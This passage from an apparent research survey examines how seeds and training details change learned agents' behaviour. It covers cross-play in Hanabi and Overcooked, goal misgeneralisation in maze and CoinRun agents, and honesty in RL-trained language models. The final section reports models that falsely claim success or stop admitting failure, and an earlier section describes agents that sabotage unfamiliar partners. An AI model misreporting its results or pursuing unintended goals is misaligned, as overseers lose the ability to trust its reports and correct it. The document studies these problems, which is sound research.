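These results combine the effects of random seed and network architecture. Each group of 12 models used four architectures with three seeds each. Each model could be paired with two others that shared its architecture and nine that didn't, so 82% of the mixed pairs differed in architecture as well as seed. With Other-Play, the models with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, and scores dropped as the networks became more complex.

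Another result from the same study suggests that changing only the seed may lower scores much less. For a trial with human players, Hu and colleagues downloaded a set of published self-play models that differed only in their seeds. The one they selected scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 in cross-play with the others. But they chose it for its cross-play score, so it was probably more compatible than a typical model. It may also have been trained with the auxiliary task, which would make it a poor comparison for plain SAD. The average loss from changing SAD's seed could be anywhere from modest to nearly total.

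*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Its baselines include four Hanabi models that an earlier study trained with a multi-player version of PPO, using different seeds. The models averaged 24.53 in self-play (standard error 0.02) and 15.63 in cross-play (standard error 2.13). Their self-play returns were almost identical, yet swapping partners lowered the average score by about 9 points. Four models are too few to estimate this drop precisely, but it is large compared with its error.

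The same method with a larger entropy bonus scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 in cross-play, so the gap almost disappeared. This fits the theory that an entropy bonus can give a task a single best policy, which must treat symmetric options alike. The larger bonus didn't work as well in Yokai, another cooperative card game, where it raised cross-play from 1.6 to 4.1 while self-play stayed at 7.5.

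### Separate runs that do work together

Bard and colleagues also trained agents with Rainbow, an improved version of deep Q-learning. These agents learned much the same strategy in every run. They mostly gave number hints, which usually meant that the partner's newest card was playable. The table shows how often the partner responded by playing that card in two separate runs.

| Number in the hint | Run 1 | Run 2 |
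|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54% |
| 2 | 52% | 48% |
| 3 | 47% | 48% |
| 4 | 37% | 43% |
| 5 | 28% | 23% |

Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) followed this up in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, training five Rainbow agents and playing 1,000 games with each pairing. Self-play scores ranged from 17.79 to 19.19 and cross-play scores from 18.30 to 19.33, with averages of 18.6 and 18.8. One agent scored higher with each of the other four than with itself. The agents played well together even though their training runs differed in length, from 37.5 to 55 million steps, as well as in seed.

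Bard and colleagues offered two guesses about why the Rainbow agents agreed when the actor-critic agents didn't, but tested neither. The Rainbow agents remembered only the most recent action, which rules out many complicated codes. They also began with so much random exploration that nearly every early game ended in a score of zero. This may have pushed all their value estimates towards zero and given every run effectively the same starting point.

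#### Simulated driving

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, found that swapping partners did almost no harm in a very different setting. They began with a policy that imitated human drivers in one city, such as Boston, and adapted it to another, such as Singapore, through self-play on a map of the new city. One policy controlled all the cars. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the original imitation policy.

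They repeated the adaptation from Boston to Singapore with five seeds and tested all 25 pairings at 19 points in training. Success rates in cross-play and self-play never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points, and both were 94.3% at the most successful checkpoint. In two further transfers between cities, the difference was at most 0.5 percentage points. Scores for how closely the cars' movements resembled human driving also barely differed between cross-play and self-play.

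The test may not have been very demanding, though. Each scene lasted nine seconds and typically had three vehicles, and about half the vehicles were stationary at the start. After adaptation, fewer than 1% of attempts involved a collision. If cars rarely have to negotiate with one another, a test provides little evidence about whether their conventions match.

The other cars did affect success rates, which fell when those cars replayed recorded human journeys instead of following a learned policy. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of shared conventions. But replayed cars can't brake or swerve in response to anyone, so this is a harsher change than swapping one learned policy for another.

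### Arbitrary codes and physical actions

One possible explanation is that actions in driving have physical consequences, whereas the extra meaning of a Hanabi hint is arbitrary. A car that brakes leaves a gap whatever the other driver has learned, but a player will take "red" to mean "play your first card" only if it knows the code. This difference probably matters but can't be the whole explanation.

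Physical actions can also depend on conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare meals together. An agent whose training partner always brought onions from the right may not react properly to a partner who brings them from the left.

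Chirra and colleagues cite results from Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game, in which ordinary self-play agents failed badly with partners from other runs. The agents came from ten seeds, and the table gives their average returns in the six kitchen layouts. It also includes programs that an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote to play the same game.

| Layout | Learned agents: self-play | Learned agents: cross-play | Written programs: self-play | Written programs: cross-play |
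|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 172 | 36 | 200 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 195 | 40 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-time coordination, simple | 145 | −81 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-time coordination, wide | 194 | −30 | 231 | 218 |

The learned agents' cross-play scores fall sharply in every layout, even though their tasks are physical. In contrast, Rainbow agents mostly learned the same code in Hanabi, although they could have used arbitrary ones.

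Partners from separate runs seem to fail together only when the game has several good strategies that don't work together and training doesn't steer the runs towards the same one. These conditions seem to matter more than whether actions are physical. The driving runs shared a human-like starting policy and a penalty for leaving it, which Wang and colleagues credit for the stable results. Other-Play and the auxiliary task steer Hanabi agents in other ways. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, report that agents from separate runs cooperated when they read the game as text through a language model, although they trained only by self-play.

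These cases differ in too many ways to show which influence is strongest. A useful experiment would be to train driving policies from scratch with several seeds and pair them in crowded scenes. If they still cooperated, the physical nature of driving would be a better explanation than the shared human-like starting point.

#### Programs written independently

The written programs in the table show how much the training goal can matter. Chirra and colleagues gave a language model the rules of a game, tools for running code, and two hours to write a program that plays it. They did this six times for each model, each time in a fresh session with differently worded instructions and no access to the other runs. The model could test its program only in self-play, but the instructions asked for one that would cooperate with independently written partners.

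With Claude Fable 5.1, cross-play scores were close to self-play scores in most layouts. Programs from different AI models also worked well together. When the researchers asked for the highest self-play score instead, the gap between self-play and cross-play widened, especially for the more capable models. Independently developed strategies can therefore be compatible, but how compatible they are can depend on the instructions the model is given.

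These runs were less independent than runs that train a network from random weights, because they all used the same pretrained model. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts, yet its programs beat every reinforcement-learning method in the comparison at cross-play. But a model can learn general ways to divide up kitchen work without memorising a layout, and all six sessions would start from those.

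### What a high cross-play score can hide

A high cross-play score shows that two policies are compatible, but compatible policies can act quite differently. Sarkar and colleagues describe two pairs of Overcooked players who divide the work in the same way but walk different routes around the kitchen. Swapping partners between the pairs doesn't change the score. The researchers consider this an advantage of cross-play because they want to ignore differences irrelevant to the task. Detecting the different routes would require comparing the states the players visit. Like any average return, a cross-play score can also miss differences in rare emergencies.

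Runs that score well together may have learned the same convention, or each may have learned to cope with many kinds of partner. Testing them with an outside partner helps to distinguish these explanations. Canaan and colleagues paired their Rainbow agents with Piers, a program that follows simple rules inspired by human play. Piers scores 16.92 with a copy of itself but scored only 7.71 to 8.83 with the Rainbow agents. The Rainbow agents cooperate well with one another but poorly with Piers, which suggests that they share a particular convention. Likewise, the PPO agents with the larger entropy bonus scored 24.43 with one another but 4.41 with a program that follows human players' conventions. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored lower with one another (19.50) but higher with that same program (14.87), without being told its conventions, so their compatibility is weaker evidence that they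 all play alike.

The trial with human players supports the same conclusion. Sudhakar and colleagues call cross-play an easily measured proxy for cooperation with completely different agents or with people. The published self-play model that scored 20.99 with other seeds averaged 9.15 points with 20 members of a board-game club. A model trained with Other-Play and the auxiliary task averaged 15.75 with the same people.

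### What a low cross-play score can exaggerate

Low cross-play scores are hard to interpret too, particularly if the researcher has trained the agents to differ. Some methods build a varied collection of partners by rewarding each new pair for scoring well together and badly with earlier pairs. Sarkar and colleagues found that this can produce *handshakes*, actions that reveal whether a partner comes from the same run. In Overcooked, one player might put a plate in an odd place. A partner from the same run picks it up, but if nobody does, the first player sabotages the game. Pairs with different handshakes may cook in almost the same way afterwards, yet their cross-play score is very low.

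They demonstrated this in a small game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line with five positions, and both must move at every step. They score well by landing on the same position, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The researchers trained one pair normally, then trained a second pair to score badly with the first. In 16% of the mixed games, a player stepped off the line. The second pair averaged 1.62 out of a possible 2 in self-play and −0.39 in cross-play.

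Their remedy, *mixed-play*, starts some training games with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play, then switches to pure self-play without warning. Agents can no longer infer from an unfamiliar situation that their partner is a stranger, so sabotage risks lowering their own self-play score. With a moderate amount of mixed-play, no agent stepped off the line, and scores rose to 2.00 in self-play and 0.20 in cross-play. Sabotage had therefore caused part of the original gap, though the second pair still had a different convention. With too much mixed-play, the second pair began to copy the first and scored perfectly with it in 24% of games.

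Agents from ordinary runs that differ only in their seeds have no incentive to sabotage unfamiliar partners, because they never meet any in training. They can still play badly together even if they share a convention, because a new partner may lead the game into positions that an agent has never seen. To find the cause, a researcher can look for the first serious mistake in each mixed game and check how both agents respond to that situation in self-play. If one agent discards after a hint and the other plays a card after the same hint, their conventions differ. If both respond in the same way, the cause is more likely to be an unfamiliar position.

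## Testing agents outside their training conditions

A new partner, a new map, a different object or a longer task can put an agent in situations it never encountered in training. Two agents that act alike in training can still act differently in these situations.

### Underspecification

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many different models that score equally well on data like the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, such as x + y = 10, which has infinitely many solutions. Training returns one solution, and an arbitrary choice such as the random seed can determine which.

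Models can also fail because their training data is misleading, which is a separate problem from underspecification. One image classifier for skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so any well-trained copy of the classifier should rely on them, whatever its seed. With underspecification, only some copies may fail, or they may fail in different ways.

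D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by retraining models with only small changes, such as a new seed. They checked that the models scored alike on ordinary test data, then gave them *stress tests*. Some scored subgroups of the data separately, some altered the data (for example, by adding noise to images), and others changed one feature of an input to see whether the output changed. The models' scores differed more on the stress tests than on ordinary test data in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. If the training data were the only problem, all the models should have got worse by about the same amount.

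Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that better scores on familiar data can't show which model will do best on unfamiliar data unless one makes further assumptions.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may get stuck or act at random. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent still acts competently, but its behaviour serves a goal that its designer didn't intend.

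*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but usually missed the coin and ran on to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" require the same moves in the training levels, so agents pursuing either goal would earn the same return there.

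Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares the probability of an agent's path if the agent were pursuing some goal with its probability under an arbitrary policy. They tried the test in a small grid where the goal had moved. The probability of goal-directed behaviour was above 99.9% for an agent that went straight to the goal's old location and about 7% for one that got stuck.

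Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a broader definition that covers other kinds of machine learning. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour there must fit some other goal. They count a system as capable if a little extra training would be enough for it to do the task well. The definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally.

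One of their examples is an agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed the new bot despite repeated penalties.

Shah and colleagues note that two settings of a network's weights can both perform well in training but behave differently in a new situation. Which one training finds depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, including the initial weights. If those tendencies outweigh chance, every seed should produce the same unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues reported consistent behaviour across several seeds in their experiments.

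#### How little return the wrong goal can cost

An agent can pursue the wrong goal and lose almost no return if training rarely includes situations where that goal and the intended one call for different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and a substitute call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. If training stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the substitute goal everywhere.

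For example, let both α and ε be 0.01. A policy that pursues the substitute goal can lose at most 1 point in 1% of levels, or 0.01 on average. Suppose the two goals require different behavior in 90% of levels after deployment, and pursuing the wrong one loses at least 0.5 points in each. The average loss is then at least 0.45. Two runs that learned different goals could therefore have average returns within 0.01 of each other in training and at least 0.45 apart after deployment.

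The theorem shows that the seed can change an agent's goal, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers have to train many agents with different seeds and test them in situations where the goals lead to different behavior.

### The yellow-line experiment

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

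In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a weakness in this test. The program shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. As a result, the agent often had no red line to choose.

They built a simpler five-by-five maze in which both objects were always visible. It had no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents with PPO and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

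In the main experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which set each agent's initial network weights and its training mazes. They trained each agent for 10 million steps to make sure they all converged. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the line, so agents that reliably reached it had the same undiscounted return.

#### Separating preference from capability

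Each agent then played the same 1,000 new mazes, each with a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Reaching either object ended the episode. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured *capability* by average episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96.

The researchers measured preference by how often the agent reached each object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. To measure how often this happens, the researchers put a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze. Agents stepped on the invisible object in about 20% of episodes, so the researchers treated 80% as a full preference.

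How often an agent picks each object has to be considered together with how many steps it takes. An agent that picks each object half the time may be wandering at random or walking efficiently to whichever is closer, and the number of steps distinguishes these cases. The average number of steps can occasionally mislead, because an agent that solves most mazes in 4 steps but gets stuck in the rest could average 200. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this was rare.

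#### The same agents with a different line

When the line was red, most of the 100 agents remained capable and strongly preferred the yellow gem, though several had no preference. This result matches the earlier finding that the behaviour was consistent across seeds.

When the researchers made the line green, many of the same agents now preferred it, while others still preferred the yellow gem. Most agents in both groups remained able to reach the objects. With a blue line, some agents became much worse at reaching either object.

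A researcher who used only the red line would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered. The agents had already learned whatever made them differ, but the red line didn't reveal it.

#### The colour-channel explanation

A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each point. Yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line from the red grid, the green grid or both, and all three methods work equally well in training.

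The table shows what is visible in each grid, or *channel*, when the background is black.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
| Blue line | Nothing | Nothing | Line |

Suppose an agent relies on the green channel. A green line looks identical to the training line in that channel, so the agent may go for it instead of the gem. A red line doesn't show up in that channel, so the agent sees only the gem. An agent that relies on the red channel should do the opposite. An apparent preference for shape or colour could therefore come from an arbitrary choice of channel.

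Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the red and green lines gave such different results because the textured backgrounds were not equally bright in all three color channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green one, these agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

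The researchers then checked whether an agent's choice between the red and green lines predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. An agent that relies on the green channel should prefer both the green line and the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

That is substantial support, but it leaves 44% unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned about shape as well as colour.

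Another result fits the explanation badly. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the line appeared only in the red channel. They expected the agents to behave alike, but when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly between the two. Agents that used only the red channel and recognised the line's shape should have chosen the yellow line, because it looks the same as the training line in that channel.

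Ramanauskas and Şimşek couldn't explain this split, but other tests of the same agents may help explain it. The agents chose between a red line and a blue or green one, and some reached the red line first in more than 80% of mazes. These agents seem to have walked around the other line to avoid it, perhaps because it looked like a wall. The green component of a yellow line might have made some of them avoid it too.

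#### One agent in 512

To look for rarer differences, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three color channels, which gives the agents more ways to detect the line. The researchers then tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, using 1,000 mazes per pair.

One agent, labelled 439 after its seed, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. None of the other 511 did both. Other agents were unusual in different ways:

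- Agent 2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable with every pair.
- Agent 2875 did worse than random play when both lines appeared in only one channel each.
- Agent 9510 lost much of its ability when the maze contained two white lines.

The researchers found these agents by applying several outlier-detection methods to a table of 512 × 22 measurements. A table this large would contain some extreme values even if the agents differed only slightly. Agent 439's preference is unlikely to be due to chance in testing, though, because 1,000 mazes give a margin of error of about three percentage points at most. The share of agents with this preference is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.005% to 1.1%, and the researchers picked out this behaviour after seeing the results.

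#### How far the result extends

Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything general about colour or shape. Real images rarely contain pure red or green, so robots with cameras might not divide in this way. The experiment is better evidence that a seed can change an agent's apparent goal than of how agents treat colour and shape.

They also warn that an explanation of one agent's behaviour may no longer hold after retraining with a new seed.

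The closest later experiment is in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained PPO agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in larger mazes, some for a single goal and others for two goals in succession. They then tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects. Individual agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object based on some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

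Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found. Goals from the first stage of training still affected behaviour after the second stage. In an expanded set of 298 agents, a model with only 57 parameters predicted each agent's preferences fairly well from its training history.

This suggests that preferences outside training are far from random, but it doesn't replicate the seed experiment. Brown and Young used one seed per agent, so they couldn't tell how much an agent's preferences would change if they retrained it with a different seed. They argue that the many related training histories partly make up for this. Those histories do help average out the effect of the seed, but they don't show how large that effect is.

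### Identical behaviour from different networks

The maze agents earned the same reward in training but made different choices in new tests. Agents can also choose identical actions throughout their original task even though their networks respond differently to the inputs.

Researchers call this multiplicity the *Rashomon effect*, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) traces the term to the statistician Leo Breiman, who used it in 2001 for different models that perform equally well on the same prediction task. Breiman's models differed in which inputs mattered most.

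*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) applies the idea to policies. It uses a stricter definition, which requires policies to differ internally yet behave identically on a task, not just score equally well.

In their task, a simulated taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Each state consisted of ten numbers, including the taxi's position, its fuel and the passenger's destination. The researchers used a program called Storm to calculate an optimal policy, then trained 100 networks with different seeds to copy the policy's action in every state.

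The networks all learned by imitation from the same complete set of examples, so the experiment doesn't show how often reinforcement-learning runs that each collect their own data would behave identically.

#### Checking that behaviour is identical

Repeated rollouts can only estimate how alike two policies are. Gross and colleagues could compare policies exactly because they had an exact model of the taxi environment. For each policy, a program began at the starting state and used the network to choose an action. It added every possible next state, with its probability, and repeated the process from each new state until it found no more.

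The result is a *Markov chain*, which lists every state the policy can reach and the probability of each move between states. Two policies with the same chain behave identically on that task, even in its rarest situations. The method needs a full formal description of the environment, which is practical for a small taxi world but not for most robots.

The 100 policies produced ten different maps. The largest group with the same map contained 82 policies, all guaranteed to complete the five jobs. The other 18 did not reliably complete them, although they had learned from the same examples.

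#### Measuring internal differences

Gross and colleagues then ran a simple form of *saliency* analysis. They calculated how much a small change in each of the ten inputs would affect the network's output, averaged this over the states, and ranked the inputs from most to least important.

The 82 policies had many different rankings, but the differences were often small. For example, fuel was second and the taxi's horizontal position third in some rankings, while others had the reverse. For all 21 policies whose rankings the paper lists, the same four inputs were in the top four places.

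The rankings are also an imperfect guide to how a policy chooses actions. They depend on the scale of each input, and a change of one unit of fuel isn't comparable to a move of one square. In all 21 listed policies, the top-ranked input was a marker that the task was finished. This marker presumably stays the same while the taxi is working, but the output can be sensitive to it even if it never varies in practice. The researchers acknowledge that they might have found a different set of policies to be internally alike if they had used another measure.

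#### Longer tasks

Gross and colleagues gave five of the identical policies more jobs to see whether hidden differences could affect behaviour. The table shows the probability of completing every job.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
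| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the five | 100% | 87.5% | 42.3% | 4.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best choice among their actions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With seven jobs, policy 2 always succeeded and policies 1 and 3 always failed. Nobody could have predicted this difference from tests on five jobs, because all five policies had identical maps in that setting.

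An *ensemble* combines several models. When the five policies voted on each action, the taxi completed seven jobs every time, while a policy picked at random would have succeeded 42.3% of the time. At eight jobs the vote always failed, which was slightly worse than picking a policy at random. Voting helps when the policies make different mistakes, but not when most of them make the same one.

The last row comes from a *permissive policy*, which allows any action that at least one of the five policies would choose. By searching through the allowed actions, the researchers found a way to complete all ten jobs with certainty. So at least one of the five policies still chose a good action wherever the taxi needed one. However, the permissive policy can't drive the taxi by itself, because something has to pick the right action from those allowed. Here, a program with an exact model of the environment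 picked it.

The main practical benefit was a smaller search. The permissive policy left 6,209 states to check, compared with 72,064 in the full model.

Gross and colleagues interpret the divergence as the networks' internal differences showing up in behaviour. That is true in the broad sense that the networks must have differed somehow. But the experiment didn't test whether policies with similar saliency rankings kept behaving alike for longer than policies with different ones, so it doesn't show that saliency can predict which policies will fail.

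### What behavioural tests miss

Using a behavioural test to predict what an agent will do in new situations requires an assumption about what the agent has learned, and several assumptions may fit the same behaviour.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a medical example. An AI system chooses between treatments A and B. In the patients it learned from, A leads to a good outcome 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, so it chooses B. Its developers then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level.

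Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the disease that the system might have learned. Both match the original data exactly, including the relationship between blood pressure and outcomes. They make different predictions for the new patients:

| Model the system might have learned | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 80% | 40% |

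A system with the first model would continue to choose B, while one with the second would switch to A. Observing more of the original patients could never show which model the system has. Two training runs could in principle produce different models that would make the same decisions until the new patients arrived.

Some predictions are still possible. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in the new setting, which is generally easier if the new condition was already common in the original data. Their analysis assumes that the observer knows the system's goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers uncertainty about the goal, and uses the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it.

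Looking inside the network can provide additional evidence, but it can also mislead. In CoinRun, the agent's value estimates were high at the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. This suggested that the agent would stop at the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The value estimates and the actions had generalised differently within a single agent.

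Changing the training data can remove a known ambiguity. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a more general method, which searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return and trains it on them. In theory, if a policy's largest shortfall is within ε of the smallest achievable, its return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, practical versions of the method worked better than ordinary training, but agents sometimes still learned the wrong goal.

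Both methods need a reward that is correct in situations where the goals would lead to different behavior. For example, someone has to decide whether an agent trained on yellow lines should prefer a red line or a yellow gem.

Comparing several runs can help find the situations that need such a decision. If agents with similar returns behave differently in a new test, training probably didn't determine what they do there. Agreement is weaker evidence that it did, since most of the yellow-line agents made the same choice until the line was green.

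## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, its actions are the *tokens* (words or parts of words) it could write next, and a rollout is one complete response. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text (*pretraining*), then usually train it to imitate example responses (*supervised fine-tuning*), and then they apply reinforcement learning.

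Separate runs usually start from the same trained network, which already has tendencies such as using one language or layout more often than others. The seed can still change the order of the training prompts and the tokens the model samples. Some runs train only a small add-on to the network, called a *LoRA adapter*, and the seed can also set the adapter's initial weights.

The reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model's average return is then the share of problems it solves, so models with similar returns have similar accuracy. Other properties of the response, such as whether the explanation is honest, don't affect this reward.

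Some developers also penalise the model for moving away from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. Training then maximises:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Many recent recipes for training models to reason leave this penalty out.

Most of the experiments below use a version of *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct responses have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The update makes every token in a correct response more likely and every token in a wrong one less likely, even if that token did not affect the answer.

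### Admitting failure

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same models repeatedly and measured how often the models admitted failing to solve a problem. The main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 865 correct solutions and 135 failed searches that ended by admitting failure. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and applying no penalty for diverging from the reference model. Each run lasted 300 steps, and at each step the model generated eight responses to each of four puzzles. The seed changed the order of the puzzles and the sampling of tokens, but every run started from the same weights.

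They tested each trained model on 20 puzzles that the starting model had failed and admitted failing, with 24 responses per puzzle. The *disclosure rate* is the share of failed responses in which the model admitted failure. In the other failed responses, it either submitted a wrong answer without comment or claimed success. In one, the model wrote that 18 − 5 − 3 makes the target of 10, claimed success, and then submitted 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which equals 15.

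The table gives the range across runs and, in brackets, the standard deviation in percentage points. It includes a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, and a second model family, OLMo.

| Model and task | Runs | Disclosure rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 26–90% (18.5) | 34–49% (4.7) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown, different starting model | 20 | 17–90% (22.0) | 53–74% (6.3) |
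| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 20 | 7–90% (25.5) | 38–49% (3.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0–99% (34.9) | 46–61% (4.4) |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77% (28.1) | 15–56% (12.2) |
| Qwen 32B, Countdown, told to report failure | 8 | 6–63% (23.8) | 30–62% (10.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown, trained with PPO | 8 | 67–81% (4.7) | 23–26% (1.3) |

In the first four rows, disclosure varied 3.5 to 8 times as much as accuracy. The 7B and 32B models also varied widely in disclosure, but their accuracy differed too much for a return-matched comparison. The 32B model had no fine-tuning on failure reports, only an instruction in the prompt, so the variation doesn't depend on that fine-tuning. The PPO runs varied much less in absolute terms, but they also solved fewer puzzles, so the algorithm may not be the reason.

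Even the 20 runs in the first row did not have strictly matched returns, since their accuracy on the 20 test puzzles differed by up to 15 points. But on the full test set of 100 puzzles, their scores varied no more than chance would produce, while their disclosure rates ranged from 13% to 93%. Accuracy and disclosure were almost uncorrelated across runs (−0.03), so there is no sign that more accurate runs were more honest.

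Some of the variation came from wording, because the main measure searched for phrases such as "unable to find" and missed admissions worded in less common ways. With the broadest version of the search, the standard deviation in the first row fell from 18.5 to 11.3 points, still more than twice the standard deviation for accuracy.

#### What an average would hide

The starting model admitted 68% of its failures on the test puzzles, and the 20 trained models averaged 63%. Ten of the trained models were above the starting rate and ten were below it. Reporting only the average would have suggested that reinforcement learning hardly affected how often the models admitted failure.

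The runs drifted apart gradually. The standard deviation of their disclosure rates was 6 points after 15 steps, 14 after 150 and 18.5 after 300. Their ranks at step 150 were only weakly correlated with their ranks at step 300 (0.14). The final rate therefore looks more like a temporary value than a lasting trait of each run, and two checkpoints from one run might differ nearly as much as two separate runs.

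Longer training sometimes made runs agree, but on bad behavior. When Feng and colleagues continued three of the 1.5B runs to step 600, the standard deviation in how often the models admitted failure fell from 27 points to 2, because all three had almost stopped doing so, with final rates of 4%, 0% and 0%. Over the same period, the standard deviation across five 7B runs rose from 31 points to 40.

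Runs also differed in how often the model falsely claimed success after failing. It did so in 9% to 28% of failures across the 20 runs of the 1.5B model, and in 2% to 59% across the 19 runs of the 7B model. Even among runs with similar accuracy, someone who relied on the model's own reports would be misled much more often by some than by others.

### Rounding errors and mid-training branches

Rounding alone can cause a similar spread. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed only whether the computer processed each batch of 32 responses all at once or in 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 equal parts and then added up the results. These six methods would give the same update in exact arithmetic, so they differ only in rounding.

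The six runs had disclosure rates from 19% to 85%, as wide a range as the 20 runs with different seeds. Their accuracy ranged from 33% to 46%. Five repeats of one of the methods gave bit-for-bit identical results. Changing the type of graphics processor also had a large effect. The disclosure rate was 79% on one type and 20% on another, at similar accuracy. A developer who retrained a model on new hardware could therefore get a very different level of honesty without changing the code, data or seed.

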